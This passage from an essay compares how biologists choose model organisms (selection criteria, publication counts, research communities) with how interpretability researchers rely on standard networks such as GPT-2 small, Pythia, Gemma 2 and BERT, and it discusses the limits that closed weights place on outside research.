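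Researchers chose the one-layer networks that learn modular addition because they could work out the whole algorithm, so these networks resemble Krogh organisms. GPT-2 small is closer to a model organism, because researchers use it to study many behaviours and hope the results apply to many other networks.

### Twenty criteria

*How to choose your research organism* (Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues, 2020) divides "convenient" into twenty criteria. The researchers started from more than 160 articles that cite a paper by Krebs on the principle, and added interviews and visits to laboratories. The last column of the table adds rough counterparts for networks, which their list does not cover.

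| Group | Criteria for choosing an organism | Counterpart for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ease of supply; access to the phenomenon; ethics | Public weights; a network that shows the behaviour |
| Tractability | Standardization; hardiness; responsiveness to experiments; available methods; risks to researchers | Small size; software for ablation |
| Resourcing | Previous use; fit with existing theory; training needed; databases and manuals | Earlier papers; published lists of features |
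| Economies | Institutional support; cost; community; affection and cultural meaning | Computing costs; colleagues who use the same network |
| Promise | Commercial uses; comparative potential; medical potential; novelty | Resemblance to networks in wide use |

Only two of the twenty criteria, comparative and medical potential, directly concern whether a finding will hold elsewhere, and neither requires the organism to be typical. For comparative potential, researchers often choose species that differ sharply, such as desert rodents and freshwater mammals with very short kidney loops. Medical potential usually means resemblance to humans, but cancer researchers study naked mole rats because these animals rarely get cancer.

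Dietrich and colleagues stress that biologists weigh the criteria differently for every project, and counting the criteria does not show how much each one matters. But some practical differences are large enough to decide the choice. The University of Michigan charged its researchers $0.44 a day to keep a mouse and $17.42 to keep a pig, so a hundred mice would cost about $16,000 a year and a hundred pigs about $636,000. American embryologists once relied on the frog *Rana pipiens*, which they could not breed in captivity or keep healthy for more than a few months. *Xenopus* resists disease and lays eggs all year. Feelings also matter, as when one biologist gave "Because sharks are cool!" as the reason for a career in shark research.

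The reasons biologists give for choosing an organism may also arise after the choice. Geneticists praise the fruit fly for its many easily recognised variants, but Morgan's group found those variants only after it began working with the fly, so the variants cannot explain why the group chose it.

In *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* (2025), the philosopher David Kaplan argues that neuroscientists seldom choose a species for its representativeness. They often adopt one that has succeeded in another field, along with its methods and equipment. Success in genetics is a reason to expect good genetic tools, but it is little evidence that the animal's brain is typical. Kaplan considers this a serious problem, concludes that many studies in neuroscience are a weak basis for extrapolation, and recommends closer attention to comparative data.

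### Publication counts

Ankeny and Leonelli argue that publication records do not generally support the common criticism that a few favoured model organisms are "swamping out" research on other species.

*Publication trends in model organism research* (Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen, 2014) covers papers in the journal *Genetics* since 1960. The share of papers on species outside the NIH list of model organisms fell sharply, to 25% in 2010, yet those papers accounted for 75% of the journal's species diversity. The number of species had risen since 1960, while overall diversity was about the same.

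The critics were therefore right about the share of papers in *Genetics* but wrong about the range of species. The 75% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the list has only thirteen entries. If diversity means the number of species, any journal that covers more than about 52 will get over 75% of them from outside the list. A species can also add to the diversity by appearing in a single paper, without a community that studies it for decades.

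Erick Peirson and colleagues made a much larger count, of 817,239 biomedical publications, in *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017). The share that used model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. The diversity of species rose from 1975 until it levelled off in the 1990s. Peirson calls the rise surprising in *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* (2017), given how often philosophers had lamented the narrowness of biology. The count also suggests that NIH-funded research may use a considerably narrower range of species than biomedical research as a whole.

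The critics can reply that such totals hide what happens in particular fields. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, counted neuroscience papers by American authors and found strong concentration:

| Subject of the paper | 1997 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* | 53 | 106 |
| All other insects | 28 | 16 |
| The fruit fly's share | 65% | 87% |

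The numbers are small, and papers on other insects did not decline significantly outside the United States. But Farris found a similar pattern for fish, where zebrafish papers rose and papers on other fish fell. The change in publications began before the change in grants, which suggests that researchers or journals started the shift and funders reinforced it.

Farris's results also help explain how this concentration could be hidden in the large counts. Neuroscience papers on rats, chickens and *Xenopus* fell as well, although all three are on the NIH list. Researchers were moving to the mouse, the fly, the zebrafish and the worm, which had the best tools for altering genes. A count that treats all the listed species as one group can show a falling total while a few of them come to dominate a field.

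A decline in model organisms' share of research does not necessarily benefit neglected species, because biologists may be turning to humans instead. In *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016) analysed a century of the journal's titles and abstracts and found that the use of *Drosophila* held steady while human genetics increased rapidly.

All these counts depend on identifying the species each paper studies. *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species* reports that at least half of the papers examined did not name the species in the title, and that a significant fraction did not name it in the abstract either. If authors leave out the species more often when they study mice than when they study salamanders, counts based on titles and abstracts will understate how common mouse studies are.

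Counts of grants have the same weakness. Yang and Du (2025), in *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds*, searched the titles and abstracts of the NIH's main type of research grant for the names of yeast, *C. elegans* and *Drosophila*. They project that by 2025 each organism's share of the funding will have fallen 44% to 69% from its highest level since 2000. But when an earlier keyword search found a decline for *Drosophila*, the NIH checked its own grant records and found none, according to *Meeting Report*, an account of a 2016 genetics conference. The NIH had better data than its critics, but it also had an interest in the result.

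### What a community provides

Biologists who join a large research community can start experiments much sooner. In the first decades of fly genetics, Morgan's group settled details such as bottle size, the food recipe and the stopper material. A newsletter, the *Drosophila Information Service*, later spread technical advice, including how to build a constant-temperature chamber. A biologist who takes up an unfamiliar species has to work all this out alone. Stefania Castagnetti, who did so, describes having to find out when the animals breed, how to obtain mature eggs and how to mount an embryo for filming.

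In *C. elegans*, a single researcher can track when genes switch on in every cell of an embryo, disable one of the genes, and see what happens to the cell, the tissue and the whole worm. Because every worm develops the same cells, another laboratory can compare its results cell by cell. Stock centres supply the strains, so the second laboratory does not have to recreate the mutant.

Databases also make results comparable across species. Their curators read each new paper and record its findings in a fixed vocabulary that links genes to defined functions and traits. *Model organism databases* uses these records to show that, although the number of papers published on fission yeast has been fairly stable at about 500 a year, each paper contains far more than it used to. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, a typical paper might describe a single gene.

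People had to create these arrangements, which Ankeny and Leonelli call a repertoire. They argue from the histories of *C. elegans* and *Arabidopsis* that the arrangements would have disappeared without skilful managers and constant appeals to funders. Many of the benefits also depend on money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an internal NIH study in which projects on model organisms won grants more often than applications in general.

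Yang and Du, who work on *C. elegans* themselves, report that at least 36 (13%) of 273 investigators supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American funder, study yeast, worms or flies, although these organisms appear in only about 4% of comparable American papers. This is a rough measure of success because it compares a share of people with a share of papers. It also can't show whether the organisms made the scientists successful or ambitious scientists chose well-equipped fields.

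Biologists may know so much about a popular species that they never try a better one. Gallant (2025), in *Biologists should embrace Earth's biodiversity as a library of solutions*, argues that they should choose the species to fit the question. In Gallant's main example, diabetes researchers studied the Gila monster, a lizard whose blood sugar stays stable through long fasts, and found a substance that doctors now use to treat type 2 diabetes. One success, picked afterwards, does not show how often unusual species are worth the effort.

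Gallant argues more convincingly that the obstacles have changed. Biologists can now sequence and edit the genes of many species, but databases, animal facilities and grant panels still favour the familiar ones. Gallant proposes shared databases that work for any species and centres that help researchers establish new ones. Arcadia Science's *A data-driven approach to match organisms and research problems* proposes a framework for finding suitable species across the tree of life. Both proposals would make it easier to choose a species for scientific reasons, but a good match for one question is not evidence that the species is typical.

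### Standard networks and their tools

Interpretability researchers have standard networks too. Three of the most familiar are GPT-2 small, the Pythia family and Google's Gemma family, represented in the table by Gemma 2.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, 2019 | EleutherAI, 2023 | Google, 2024 |
| Number of weights | 124 million | 14 million to 12 billion | 2 to 27 billion |
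| Training text | Not released | Public at release | Not released |
| Copies saved during training | Not released | 154 for each network | Not released |
| Main attraction | Many earlier studies; runs on a laptop | Comparisons across sizes, seeds and stages of training | Larger networks with ready-made features |

Each network suits different questions. Only Pythia lets researchers follow a circuit as it forms, or check for it in a network trained from a second seed, without training anything themselves, which is why Trott used it to study when attention heads appear. Gemma is more convenient for researchers who want to start from features, because Google's Gemma Scope supplies *sparse autoencoders* for the Gemma 2 networks. These are separate networks that re-describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands.

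GPT-2 small has acquired similar tools piecemeal. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists six sets of sparse autoencoders for it, which OpenAI, Apollo Research and others released between December 2023 and July 2024. Researchers can use several sets to check a result, but they have no standard list of the network's features, so two people who study "the features of GPT-2 small" may be studying different things. Even for the same kind of activation, the site has autoencoders with about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

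Shared software has an effect like that of the fly newsletter. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how networks respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. The replication used the same two networks, GPT-2 small and a Pythia network with 6.9 billion weights, and added Llama 3.1. Adding a third network took relatively little work because the replication used TransformerLens, a library for inspecting and altering many networks in the same way. The original experiments' code was harder to use because it was scattered over several versions and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run.

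Networks can be copied exactly, so in this respect they are better standardised than any animal. Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small has the same network that OpenAI released in 2019, whereas laboratory strains change over the generations, and genetically identical mice behave differently in laboratories in Albany and Edmonton. Exact copies make results easier to repeat but no more likely to hold for other networks.

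### How concentrated interpretability is

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) counts the networks studied in one branch of interpretability, research on what language models know about syntax. Google's BERT, from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. The review attributes this to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. All three reasons would fit in the list by Dietrich and colleagues, and none concerns whether BERT is typical.

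Syntax is a narrow topic, so this concentration is best compared with that of a narrow field such as insect neuroscience, where the fruit fly's share was 87%. It seems far higher than in biomedicine, where all the listed model organisms together appear in about a fifth of papers, but biomedicine is a much broader field. The count is also weak evidence about research on circuits, which developed later and uses other networks. Trott, Tigges and colleagues, and Bayat Makou and colleagues all used Pythia networks, but three examples don't show how common that choice is. Counting would be fairly easy, because papers on circuits nearly always name the networks they study.

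Perhaps more important, only 13% of the studies in the review compare networks like BERT with networks like GPT-2. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next token from the text before it. Researchers began mostly with BERT's type and later moved to GPT-2's, but they ran few of the experiments that would show which earlier findings also held for the new standard organism.

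The networks that interpretability researchers ultimately want to understand are replaced every few months, so an unchanged standard network can become less like them every year. Biologists seldom face this problem. A mouse is about as closely related to a human as it was a century ago, so old findings about mice keep most of their relevance.

### Closed weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their most capable networks. Outsiders can send these networks prompts and read the answers, but they can't ablate an attention head or train a sparse autoencoder on their activations. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals because they worked at Anthropic, and researchers elsewhere cannot repeat their interventions on it.

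Medical researchers cannot experiment freely on people, but they can take blood, sequence genomes and study patients who happen to carry a mutation. Outside researchers studying a closed network have little more than its outputs, which are weak evidence of its mechanism.

Although some companies keep their weights closed, outsiders can still study large networks. The Chinese company Moonshot has published the roughly one trillion weights of Kimi K2. But storing them takes about a terabyte even at one byte each, while GPT-2 small needs about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. A large open network for which nobody has published features is like a species with a sequenced genome but no stock centre. Researchers can study it, but the first group to do so has to build the tools and pay for the computing, so many will reasonably choose Pythia or Gemma instead.

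The resulting sample leaves out the networks that many people most want to know about. Companies disclose too little about how they train these closed networks for outsiders to judge whether they are like open ones inside. If they are, the omission does little harm. A company could help by running published tests on its own networks and reporting both successes and failures. For example, it could check whether a circuit found in Pythia has the same steps in a closed network. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's measurements, but they would have some evidence about networks they could not choose to study.
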